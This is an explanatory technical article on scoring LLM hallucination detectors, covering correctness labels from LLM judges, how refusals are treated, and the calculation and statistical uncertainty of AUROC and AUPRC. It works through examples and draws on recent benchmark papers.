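# Scoring Hallucination Detectors: AUROC, Correctness Labels from LLM Judges, and the Handling of Refusals

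## What is needed to score a hallucination detector

Large language models sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucinations. A hallucination detector gives each of a model's answers a detector score, a number for how likely the answer is to be wrong. By the usual convention, a higher score means a mistake is more likely. A developer can use the scores to decide when to withhold an answer, warn the user, or check the facts before replying.

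To test a hallucination detector, researchers need questions with known answers (the reference answers), a model's own answers to those questions, a detector score for each model answer, and a correctness label for each, "correct" or "incorrect", which they treat as the truth. They then drop the answers they do not want to count and summarize the rest in one number, usually the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a random incorrect answer has a higher detector score than a random correct one.

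Each of these parts involves choices, and for years each paper made its own, so detectors' scores were hardly comparable across papers. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *OpenHalDet* by running 16 published detectors through a single pipeline on 17 datasets, which range from trivia to summaries, mathematics, computer code and the use of software tools. Four models from the Llama and Qwen families wrote the answers, and a fifth, larger model answered part of the material. The pipeline dates from June 2026 and is fairly representative of current practice.

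### One question from start to finish

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) includes among its examples a trivia question about which European country has "fado" as its national music. The reference answer is "Portugal". Other questions have several acceptable answers, such as "Shakespeare" and "William Shakespeare" for the writer of *Hamlet*, and some datasets also list known wrong answers. Li and colleagues keep both the acceptable and the wrong answers where they exist.

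Next, the model answers the question. Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat 70B replied "Portugal." Farquhar and colleagues sampled this answer at a low temperature, which reduces the randomness in the choice of words, so that it would be close to the model's best attempt. Some of their datasets include a passage that contains the answer, but they withheld these passages because the models made too few mistakes with them to test a detector.

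Now the detector score. Their detector is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers disagree when it answers the same question again and again. They sampled ten more answers at a higher temperature, put two answers in the same group when each implies the other, and computed the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c. The paper prints three of the extra fado answers, and all three name Portugal. One meaning holds all the probability, so the score is 0. In contrast, the extra answers to a question about the function of the protein STARD10 include three different meanings: regulating the cell's skeleton, suppressing genetic recombination, and a role in fat metabolism. If each meaning gets a third of the probability, the score is ln 3, or about 1.10.

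Neither calculation used the reference answer. A detector is useful only if it works on questions whose answers nobody has looked up.

The correctness label comes from comparing the model's answer with the reference answer. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the question and both answers, and asked it to reply yes or no to whether the answers mean the same thing. A language model used this way is called an LLM judge. The fado answer is correct because the model's answer and the reference are both "Portugal". The STARD10 answer is incorrect because the reference is a lipid transfer protein, while the model's main answer was an inhibitor of a signalling pathway. Before LLM judges became common, researchers often counted shared words instead. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced semantic entropy, accepted an answer as correct when its word overlap with the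 reference passed a threshold. Recent detector papers such as *DRIFT* (2026) and *CHORD* (2026) use an LLM judge.

Li and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini as a judge to label each answer as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, where abstention means that the model explicitly stated that it did not know. They then exclude abstentions and answers for which the judge returned no valid label. If the model had replied that it did not know where fado comes from, the question would have been excluded. Because its answer was labelled correct, the question is kept.

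The last requirement is a summary number, the AUROC. It is the share of all pairs of one incorrect and one correct answer in which the detector gives the incorrect answer the higher score. For example, the detector ranked the STARD10 and fado answers correctly, because the STARD10 answer is incorrect and scored 1.10, while the fado answer is correct and scored 0. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and dataset.

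### Where detector scores come from

Semantic entropy is one of four kinds of detector that come up again and again.

The simplest kind of detector uses the probabilities that the model gave to its own words. The standard measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities of the tokens (the word-pieces in which a model writes). If "Portugal" came out as two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the perplexity would be about 1.18. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, it would be about 4.1, and the answer would look much more doubtful.

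Semantic entropy measures how much repeated samples disagree. It groups the samples by meaning because a model can be unsure how to word an answer it is quite sure of. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the exact wordings is 0.94, but merging the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33.

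A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it produces each word. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used a simple probe that takes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and converts it to a probability. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, it reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Training a probe also requires correctness labels, so any fault in the labels affects both training and testing.

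Last, one can prompt the model with its own answer and have it output its confidence in that answer as a number between 0 and 1. The detector score is one minus that number.

Li and colleagues applied all of these to the same answers. The table gives the AUROC for answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

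| Detector | What it needs besides the answer | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | Five more sampled answers and their probabilities | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| SAPLMA, a probe | Internal activations and labelled answers for training | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Stated confidence | One more short reply | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The TruthfulQA column is based on only 154 answers, so small differences within it are not meaningful, but the drop from the TriviaQA column is large enough to matter. An AUROC describes how a detector performs on a particular dataset with a particular model, and it is nearly meaningless when quoted without naming both.

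A detector's score also depends on how it is implemented. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy scored well above a classifier on the model's activations, 0.790 to 0.687. Li and colleagues found the reverse. Averaged over all datasets for one small Llama model, semantic entropy scored 0.62 and SAPLMA, also a classifier on activations, scored 0.75. But the later study used five samples instead of ten, a smaller model to group the answers by meaning, newer models to write them, and many tasks unlike trivia. Readers can't tell from the two papers which of these differences caused the reversal. A shared pipeline makes the comparison within it fair but doesn't guarantee that each detector performs at its best, and Li and colleagues warn that their versions may not match the original set-ups.

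They use the test set itself to decide which direction of a score counts as "riskier," which calls for some caution. No AUROC in their tables falls below 0.50, which is what one would see if they flipped the sign of any detector that ranked answers backwards. In real use, there are no labels to show that the sign needs flipping.

### Judge or detector

The same language model can serve as a judge or as a detector, and the prompts for the two roles are easy to confuse. Li and colleagues use both. Their judge is given the question, the model's answer and a list of "Acceptable Truths", so it only needs to compare two short texts. Their self-evaluation detector is given only the question and the answer, and has to end its reply with "Correct" or "Incorrect". Because it has no reference answer, it needs knowledge of the subject to assess the answer.

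A language model without a reference answer cannot safely supply the labels. Its judgments are guesses, like the scores being tested, and a detector that makes the same mistakes would look better than it is. On the TriviaQA answers above, self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.76, which is respectable for a detector but far too low for labels that are treated as the truth.

A labeller needs evidence that the detector lacks, and a reference answer is just the easiest kind to use. Obeso and colleagues worked with long answers full of names, dates and citations, for which no reference answers exist, so they had Claude 4 Sonnet check each item by web search. This is a legitimate way to make labels, though a noisy one. A human annotator agreed with the model on 84% of a sample of 50 items. When the researchers planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia text, the procedure caught 80.6% of them and wrongly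 flagged 15.8% of the untouched items.

### A rate, an AUROC and a judge's accuracy

The percentages in papers on hallucination measure different things. The hallucination rate is how often the model that writes the answers gets them wrong. The AUROC measures the detector's performance, and the judge's accuracy measures the quality of the labels. How often a model hallucinates doesn't determine how good its detector is.

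*HALP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, reports all three. The hallucination rate ranged from 46.90% in the worst subject area to 5.85% in the best. In the worst area, the detector's AUROC was 0.456, slightly worse than chance. Its highest AUROC was 0.863, in an area with a hallucination rate of 7.14%, but it reached only 0.713 where the rate was lowest. The judge, GPT-4, matched the consensus of human annotators in 97% of cases, which is evidence that the labels are reliable but doesn't measure how well the detector works.

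Confusing the first two can inflate the reported hallucination rate. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its developers ran a detector, Lynx-70B, over 2,989 answers. They then had another model, GPT-5, re-read every flagged answer, and counted only contradictions and unsupported additions as hallucinations. Between 36% and 57% of the flagged answers, depending on the version of the system, were hallucinations. Many of the others were refusals or merely incomplete. Treating the share of flagged answers as the hallucination rate would have overstated it by a factor of roughly 1.8 to 2.8.

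### "Incorrect" as a stand-in for "hallucinated"

The detector is supposed to find hallucinations, but the labels mark incorrect answers. Papers seldom discuss this substitution, which matters in other cases, though not for the fado question.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* that a hallucination is an answer inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it was given. A model whose training data end in September 2023 might answer "Tokyo" when asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place. A judge whose reference answer is Paris 2024 would mark this incorrect, although the model has made nothing up. If the model is instead given a document that places the 2024 Games in Cape Town and asked where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is true but unfaithful to the source, so it is a hallucination under their definition. A judge would mark it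 incorrect only if the reference answer came from the document rather than an encyclopedia.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, defines hallucination more broadly, as any statement that conflicts with real-world facts, which would include Tokyo. The narrower definition seems to better describe what goes wrong inside a model, but it is very hard to apply because almost nobody can search a model's training data. For short factual questions, even Bang and colleagues draw on Wikipedia, assume that the models trained on it, and count incorrect answers as hallucinations.

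Neither "correct" nor "incorrect" describes a refusal well. If the right answer is "Portugal", a judge with only these two labels is likely to mark "I don't know" incorrect, although the model has asserted nothing false. The labels also don't distinguish "Spain, I think, but I'm not sure" from a plain "Spain". *HalluScore* (2026) classes the hedged answer as an error and only the plain one as a hallucination, and for these reasons *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) objects to correctness as the main measure.

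The substitution also favours some detectors over others. Farquhar and colleagues built semantic entropy to find confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that another sample would have produced a different one. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) draws a similar line between random inventions and falsehoods that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them. A model that has learned a popular myth will repeat it in all ten samples, so the entropy will be near zero while the answer is labelled "incorrect". This counts as a miss for semantic entropy, although the method was not designed to catch that kind of mistake. This is why Farquhar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. The 0.54 on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around such myths, is therefore about what one would expect, although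 perplexity did hardly better there.

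## Computing the AUROC and its margin of error

The AUROC is the area under the ROC curve. Each point on the curve comes from choosing a cut-off and flagging every answer whose detector score is at or above it. The true positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that are flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of correct answers that are flagged. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all cut-offs.

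### Ten answers

Say a model has given ten answers. The four incorrect ones have detector scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and the six correct ones have 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1.

The detector flags nothing when the cut-off is above 0.9, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner. Lowering the cut-off to 0.8 catches two incorrect answers with no false alarms, so the curve rises straight up to 0.5. At 0.7 the detector flags its first correct answer, and the curve moves right by one sixth. At 0.5 the detector flags one incorrect and one correct answer together, so the curve slants up and to the right. At 0.4 the curve moves right again. At 0.3 the detector catches the last incorrect answer, and the curve reaches the top with half of the correct answers flagged. The curve then runs along the top edge to the right corner.

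The area is the average height of six columns of equal width, one for each correct answer. The heights are 0.5, 0.625 (the middle of the slanted piece), 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.8125.

The other way to compute the AUROC needs no curve:

AUROC = P(incorrect scores higher than correct) + ½ P(tie)

Four incorrect and six correct answers make 24 pairs. The incorrect answers at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all six correct answers, which gives 12 pairs. The one at 0.5 scores higher than four, ties with one and scores lower than the one at 0.7, which gives 4.5 because a tie counts as half. The one at 0.3 scores higher than three. The total is 19.5 out of 24, or 0.8125 again.

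The two methods agree because adding up the columns also adds up the won pairs, one correct answer at a time. For example, the column for the correct answer at 0.7 has a height of 0.5 because two of the four incorrect answers score above 0.7. A tie makes the curve slant across a rectangle, leaving half of the rectangle under the curve, so the tie counts as half a point.

Papers differ in which class they call positive. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) uses the convention above, in which incorrect answers should have higher uncertainty. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) give the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one. The AUROC is the same either way, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores cancel out.

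### Only the order counts

Squaring all ten scores, or multiplying them by 100, would not change the count of 19.5 wins. This is why one can use the AUROC to compare entropy scores, which may run from 0 to 2.3, with stated confidences between 0 and 1. It also means that the AUROC does not measure whether a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of error, so checking that requires other measures.

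A value clearly below 0.5 means the detector tends to give the correct answers higher scores. Reversing all the scores turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so the AUROC for the ten answers would fall from 0.8125 to 0.1875.

Detectors sometimes rank answers backwards in practice. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tested nine methods on models that answer questions about medical images. One method, RadFlag, had an AUROC below 0.5 on four of the five models, including 0.37 on answers by MedGemma-4B.

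Flipping the sign to report 0.63 biases the AUROC upward if the test results decide the direction. With 100 answers per class, a detector that outputs pure noise would then average about 0.53 instead of 0.5.

The right direction for a score can also change from one setting to the next. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) checked the direction of each score on a small labelled validation set. On questions about audio, agreement among a model's repeated answers was associated with wrong answers for Gemini but with right answers for MiniCPM. A direction chosen for one model may therefore be wrong for another.

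### Ties

Counting a tie as half a point is sensible because it gives exactly 0.5 to a detector that assigns every answer the same score. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) prints a formula that counts only strict wins. On the ten answers, that formula would give 19 out of 24, or 0.79, and counting ties as full wins would give 0.83.

The difference is small there because only one pair is tied. Now suppose a yes-or-no detector flags only the answers scored 0.9 and 0.8. It catches half of the mistakes and raises no false alarms. Twelve pairs are wins and the other twelve are ties, so the AUROC is 0.75 with half credit and 0.5 with the strict formula, which makes a useful detector look no better than chance. Standard software gives half credit for ties, so a paper may state the strict formula even if its code used half credit.

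Ties are common because many detectors produce only a few distinct scores. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B how confident it was in its labels for SST-2, a dataset of sentences to classify as positive or negative. It gave only eight different values, and more than half of its answers were 95%. If that value is equally common among right and wrong labels, over a quarter of all pairs are ties, and choosing half credit over strict credit raises the AUROC by more than 0.12.

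Ties affect the AUROC only when a correct and a wrong answer have the same score. Brom and Weigang tested Jev, a commercial model that picks one of several options and returns probabilities rounded to two decimals. On 1,000 requests in Portuguese, 728 answers had a probability of exactly 1.00. Only four of those were wrong, so pairing them with the 724 correct ones gives 2,896 tied pairs out of about 50,000. Counting these ties differently can change the AUROC of 0.905 by no more than 0.03 in either direction.

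Detectors based on sampling give coarse scores when the samples are few. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured self-consistency, the share of a model's sampled answers that agree with the majority. With two samples, this share can only be 0.5 or 1. Across their science and engineering tasks, self-consistency had an average AUROC of 0.666 with two samples and 0.755 with eight. Averaging self-consistency with the model's stated confidence raised the two-sample figure to 0.802. They attribute this gain to the two signals complementing each other, which is probably true, but some of it may come from breaking ties.

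Papers differ on how to compare detectors that give coarse scores with detectors that give fine ones. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) sorted the continuous scores of its baselines into five bins, to match a method that states its confidence in words. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compared its own continuous scores with the yes-or-no marks of other models, and called the difference in resolution a genuine difference in capability. Keeping the continuous scores seems better for choosing a detector, since a developer would have them to work with, while binning is better for testing whether the underlying signal is good.

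### The standard error

Another sample of questions would have given a different AUROC. A formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 estimates how different, using only the AUROC A, the number m of incorrect answers and the number n of correct ones:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)  and  Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ approximates the chance that two random incorrect answers both outscore the same correct one. Q₂ approximates the chance that one random incorrect answer outscores two correct ones. The formula includes both terms because pairs that share an answer are not independent, so 10,000 pairs carry much less information than 10,000 independent pairs would.

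With an AUROC of 0.80 and 100 answers in each class, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. The bracket comes to 9.84. Dividing it by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.031. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 0.74 to 0.86. Many published gaps between detectors are smaller than the width of this interval.

The same calculation for other class sizes, with the AUROC still at 0.80, gives:

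| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190 | 0.085 | 0.63–0.97 |
| 50 | 950 | 0.038 | 0.73–0.87 |
| 50 | 9,950 | 0.038 | 0.73–0.87 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.031 | 0.74–0.86 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.014 | 0.77–0.83 |

Adding nine thousand correct answers barely reduces the AUROC's margin of error when there are only 50 incorrect ones. In the ten-answer example, the four incorrect answers score higher than 100%, 100%, 75% and 50% of the correct ones (counting ties as half), and the AUROC is the average of these four percentages. More correct answers would make each percentage more precise, but the AUROC would still be an average of only four numbers, so the size of the smaller class limits its precision.

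The fewer mistakes a model makes, the less precisely we can measure its detector's AUROC. On the 1,000 Portuguese requests, Jev made 53 mistakes, and its AUROC had a 95% interval of 0.862 to 0.943. Laya, an open model, made 269 mistakes on the same requests and had a narrower interval of 0.798 to 0.852.

A test set can also have too few correct answers. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested four detectors on two small models, with 200 trivia questions each. By their labels, the Llama model got only 12 questions right and the Qwen model only 5, though strict word matching may partly explain these low counts. Semantic entropy had the lowest AUROC of the four detectors on Llama (0.691) and the highest on Qwen (0.892). These results are too uncertain to support their conclusion that the ranking of detectors "actively inverts" between models. The interval for the 0.691 runs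 from 0.499 to 0.859, and on Qwen the best and worst detectors differ by only 0.036. Mittal and Mittal also note that no winner is distinguishable from the runners-up.

### The bootstrap

Hanley and McNeil's formula assumes a certain shape for the distributions of the scores, but the bootstrap doesn't. It draws answers at random from the test set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, so some answers appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the AUROC of this new set, repeats the process 1,000 or 2,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For Jev, the formula would give about ±0.055, somewhat wider than the roughly ±0.04 that Brom and Weigang got from the bootstrap.

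A stratified bootstrap draws from the incorrect and the correct answers separately, which keeps the size of each class fixed. This is necessary when one class is very small, because an ordinary draw may miss that class and leave the AUROC undefined. The AUROC is also undefined when all the answers in a whole test set have the same label, which is why *HalluScan* (2026) had to exclude 3 of its 12 combinations of model and subject.

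The "±" in a results table sometimes measures a different kind of uncertainty. Del and colleagues generated ten responses per question and resampled from these while keeping the questions fixed, so their ± values reflect chance in sampling the responses but not in choosing the questions. For self-consistency on Gemini's answers, *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* reports a standard deviation of 0.005 over 100 reruns with different data splits, and a bootstrap interval over questions of 0.576 to 0.618. That interval corresponds to a standard error of about 0.011, more than twice the standard deviation over reruns. A trained detector's AUROC also varies with its training data. *PARALLAX* (2026) resamples only the test set and does not retrain its probes, so its intervals don't include this variation.

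### Two detectors on the same answers

Researchers usually want to know whether one detector beats another, and looking at whether their intervals overlap is a poor way to find out. If both detectors score the same answers, an unlucky draw of questions tends to hurt both, and much of the luck cancels in the difference. The standard error of the difference is

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂)

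where r is the correlation between the two AUROCs over repeated samples. Take two detectors with standard errors of 0.031 and a gap of 0.05. If they were tested on separate sets of answers, r would be 0, the standard error of the difference would be 0.044, and the gap would be unremarkable. On shared answers with r = 0.8, it would be 0.020, and the gap would be two and a half standard errors wide.

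DeLong's test estimates the correlation from the data. For each incorrect answer, it computes the share of correct answers that score lower, and for each correct answer, the share of incorrect answers that score higher, counting ties as half. It does this for both detectors, then calculates how much each detector's shares vary and how much the two detectors' shares vary together. For the single detector in the ten-answer example, this method gives a standard error of 0.15, which matches Hanley and McNeil's formula to two decimals. The 95% interval would run from 0.52 to above 1, the maximum possible AUROC, so ten answers can establish very little. The test is standard in medical imaging. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) used it to compare three versions of a classifier with a baseline on the same images, and adjusted the p-values for the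 three comparisons.

The paired bootstrap does the same job by repeatedly resampling the questions, computing both AUROCs on each resample and recording the difference. *The First Token Knows* (2026) used it to compare a low-compute detector, which relies on the first token of a single answer, with three alternatives on two datasets and three models. The first-token detector was significantly better than one alternative in all six settings, another in four and the third in three. On TriviaQA with answers from Mistral, two of its three advantages could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.30 and 0.42). *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) counts the settings in which the interval for the difference lies above, across or below zero, which is more informative than putting the highest number in each column in bold.

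*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) finds that the leading method's interval overlaps a competitor's on all seven of its datasets. One method may still be better than the other, but we can't tell from their separate intervals.

### What is ranked

The units so far have been whole answers, but a detector can also score claims, entities such as names and dates, or single tokens. The AUROC then measures how well the detector separates correct from incorrect units of that kind.

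Obeso and colleagues ranked different units for different tasks in the same table. Their probe scores every token. In long answers they ranked entities, giving each the highest score of any of its tokens. In trivia they ranked only the entity that answers the question. In mathematics, which has no such entities, they ranked whole solutions by their highest-scoring token. For Llama-3.3-70B, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers, 0.95 on trivia and 0.86 on mathematics. Picking out one wrong name among dozens in an essay is a different task from deciding whether a single answer is wrong, so the higher AUROC does not show that the probe finds errors more easily in trivia than in essays.

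*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* computes AUROC only over tokens from incorrect responses. This AUROC therefore measures how well a detector locates the error in a response already known to contain one. A detector could score very well and still raise constant false alarms on correct responses.

Smaller units also produce misleadingly narrow intervals, because entities from the same response are not independent pieces of evidence. If a model knows nothing about a person, most of the dates and places in its biography of that person will be wrong.

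The clearest example of how the resampling unit affects an AUROC's margin of error comes from a neighbouring field. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o recognises books that may have been in its training data. It scored 10,962 paragraphs from 24 books and reported a paragraph-level AUROC of 0.63. Treating the paragraphs as independent gave an interval of 0.62 to 0.65, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. Resampling whole books gave 0.504 to 0.750, which barely excludes chance. The second interval is wider because the effective sample was 24 books, only five of which belonged to the smaller class.

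When they averaged the scores within each book and ranked the books, the AUROC rose to 0.79, because averaging hundreds of paragraphs reduces noise. They also tried an earlier paper's method, which picks the best cut-off on the test data, turns each book's score into a yes or no, and computes the AUROC from that. On the paywalled text, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.62. Reducing scores to yes or no discards information, so a gain like this should be attributed to choosing the cut-off on the test data.

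The remedy for hallucination detectors is to resample whole responses, or whole questions if each has several responses, so that all the data from one response or question stays together.

### Pooling

Researchers with several datasets can compute an AUROC for each one, or pool all the answers and compute a single AUROC. Pooling adds pairs in which the incorrect answer comes from one dataset and the correct answer from another, and these pairs can largely determine the result.

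A detector can get a high AUROC on pooled data just by telling the datasets apart. Suppose an easy dataset has 90 correct and 10 incorrect answers, a hard one has 10 correct and 90 incorrect, and the detector gives every easy answer 0.2 and every hard answer 0.8. Within each dataset all pairs are ties, so both AUROCs are 0.5. When the datasets are pooled, the detector ranks 8,100 of 10,000 pairs correctly and ties 1,800, for an AUROC of 0.90.

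Pooling can also give a good detector a low AUROC. Suppose that on the easy dataset the correct answers score 0.6 and the incorrect ones 0.9, while on the hard dataset the correct answers score 0.1 and the incorrect ones 0.4. The AUROC is 1 on each dataset, but the pooled AUROC is 0.19, because most of the pairs compare an incorrect answer from the hard dataset, which scores 0.4, with a correct answer from the easy one, which scores 0.6. Real scores can shift like this when answers in one dataset are longer or have a different format.

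Milder versions occur in practice. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* used four groups of questions, on which accuracy ranged from about 0.4 to over 0.8. For MiniCPM's answers, the model's stated probability of being right had a pooled AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.650 for the paper's own combined score. When AUROC was instead computed within each group and averaged, the order reversed, at 0.656 and 0.660. The stated probabilities were higher on the easier groups, which raised their pooled AUROC.

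The problem can also arise within a single dataset under cross-validation, because each fold is scored by a detector trained on the other folds, and these detectors may use different scales. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, pooling the scores from all folds instead of averaging the folds' AUROCs changed which method won on three of seven datasets.

The mix of mistakes in a dataset similarly affects the AUROC. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) divides hallucinations into two kinds and shows that the overall AUROC is an average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common they are. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 on one kind and 0.55 on the other, its overall AUROC is 0.80 when the harder kind makes up 30% of the mistakes, and 0.66 when it makes up 70%. A detector can therefore have different AUROCs on two models even if it detects each kind of hallucination equally well in both.

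The same reasoning applies to individual questions when each has several answers. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the exact relation:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions)

Here λ is the share of incorrect–correct pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. A score that depends only on the question has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5, since all of those pairs are ties. With one answer per question, as in most tests of hallucination detectors, λ is zero and the AUROC depends only on comparisons between answers to different questions.

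Bulut reconstructed a published probe that predicts from the first few tokens whether a model will solve a mathematics problem. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 when all attempts were pooled, but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. Its score apparently tracked how hard the problem was, rather than which attempts would fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) found the same pattern for AI agents. Over 99.93% of the pooled pairs in that study compared different combinations of model and task, and a score based only on difficulty had an AUROC of 0.945 pooled and 0.500 within tasks.

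A pooled AUROC gives a detector credit for telling hard questions from easy ones, and how much of a problem that is depends on what the detector is for. A user who gets one answer to one question benefits from a warning that the question is hard. Semantic entropy, as usually computed, gives one score per question, so its within-question AUROC would be 0.5, but it would still be useful to this user. A developer who wants to pick the best of ten answers to the same question needs the within-question AUROC. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports both. On TruthfulQA, one of its detectors, HARP, dropped noticeably more than the others from the pooled to the within-question AUROC, so more of its pooled score came from telling questions apart.

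For several datasets, researchers usually compute an AUROC for each and average them with equal weight, as Farquhar and colleagues did to get 0.790 for semantic entropy. This removes comparisons between answers from different datasets, but it gives a noisy set of 200 answers as much influence as a set of 1,000, so each dataset's AUROC and interval belong in the paper too. A pooled AUROC is the better guide only when a product will receive the same mixture of questions and apply one cut-off to all of them.

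## Choosing measures to report beside the AUROC

The AUROC compares one incorrect answer with one correct answer at a time, so it doesn't depend on how often the model is wrong. But that frequency matters a great deal to anyone who has to act on a detector's warnings.

### The base rate

Suppose a detector, at some cut-off, flags 80% of the incorrect answers and 10% of the correct ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are incorrect, it flags 400 incorrect answers and 50 correct ones. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are incorrect, is 400 out of 450, or 89%. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers are incorrect, it flags 40 incorrect answers and 95 correct ones, so its precision falls to 30%, although its ROC curve hasn't changed.

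The general formula is

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of incorrect answers (the base rate), t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate.

Test sets often contain a higher proportion of mistakes than a product would produce, sometimes by design. Precision measured on such a set won't carry over to real use, but a reader who knows t and f can put a more realistic π into the formula.

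### The precision-recall curve

Recall is another name for the true positive rate. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall across all cut-offs, and the area under it is the AUPRC. The usual way to compute the AUPRC is to lower the cut-off step by step, note the precision each time the cut-off reaches another incorrect answer, and average these precisions. For the ten answers in the previous section, the precisions are 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.57, so the AUPRC is 0.79.

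The chance level of the AUPRC varies with the share of incorrect answers. A detector that gives every answer the same score has an AUPRC equal to that share, as Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, a test of 46 detectors. For the ten answers, the chance level is 0.4.

An AUPRC is easy to misread without its chance level, which is the proportion of answers that are hallucinations. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, the RadFlag detector had an AUPRC of 73.1% on MedGemma-4B's answers, 76.5% of which were hallucinations. RadFlag therefore did worse than a constant score would have, consistent with its AUROC of 37.0%. A detector based on average token entropy had nearly the same AUPRC, 74.8%, on Lingshu-32B's answers, but only 44.1% of those were hallucinations,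 so this detector did much better than chance.

Two detectors with similar AUROCs on the same model can have very different AUPRCs. On Lingshu-32B, average and maximum token entropy had AUROCs of 74.6% and 74.7%, but AUPRCs of 74.8% and 62.0%. The base rate is the same for both, so the difference must come from the ranking. Average entropy had fewer correct answers among its highest scores, which makes it more useful to a reviewer who has time to check only the most suspicious answers.

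Researchers disagree about whether the AUPRC is the better measure when mistakes are rare. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image analysis, warns that the AUROC neglects precision when one class is rare. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* calls the AUPRC more informative for its task because few tokens in a response are hallucinated. However, *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that imbalance alone doesn't make the AUPRC better for comparing models, and that the AUPRC can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positives are common. For a hallucination detector, this could mean rewarding progress in subjects where the model often errs over equal progress where it seldom does. This argument seems right about comparing models. The better reason to report the AUPRC is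 that it reflects how many flagged answers are false alarms, which matters to whoever reads them.

The choice of positive class can change the AUPRC a lot, although it doesn't affect the AUROC. If 5% of answers are incorrect, the chance level of the AUPRC is 0.05 when incorrect answers are the positive class and 0.95 when correct answers are. *Metrics reloaded* recommends treating the rare class as positive.

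The AUPRC also depends on how the software fills the gaps between points on the curve. Joining them with straight lines can greatly inflate the area when a detector has few distinct scores. For example, if the detector from the start of this section outputs only "flag" or "don't flag" and 5% of answers are incorrect, the step-by-step method gives an AUPRC of 0.25, while straight lines starting from a precision of 1 at zero recall give 0.55.

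### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

The AUROC averages over all cut-offs, but a product usually uses only one. Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at that cut-off.

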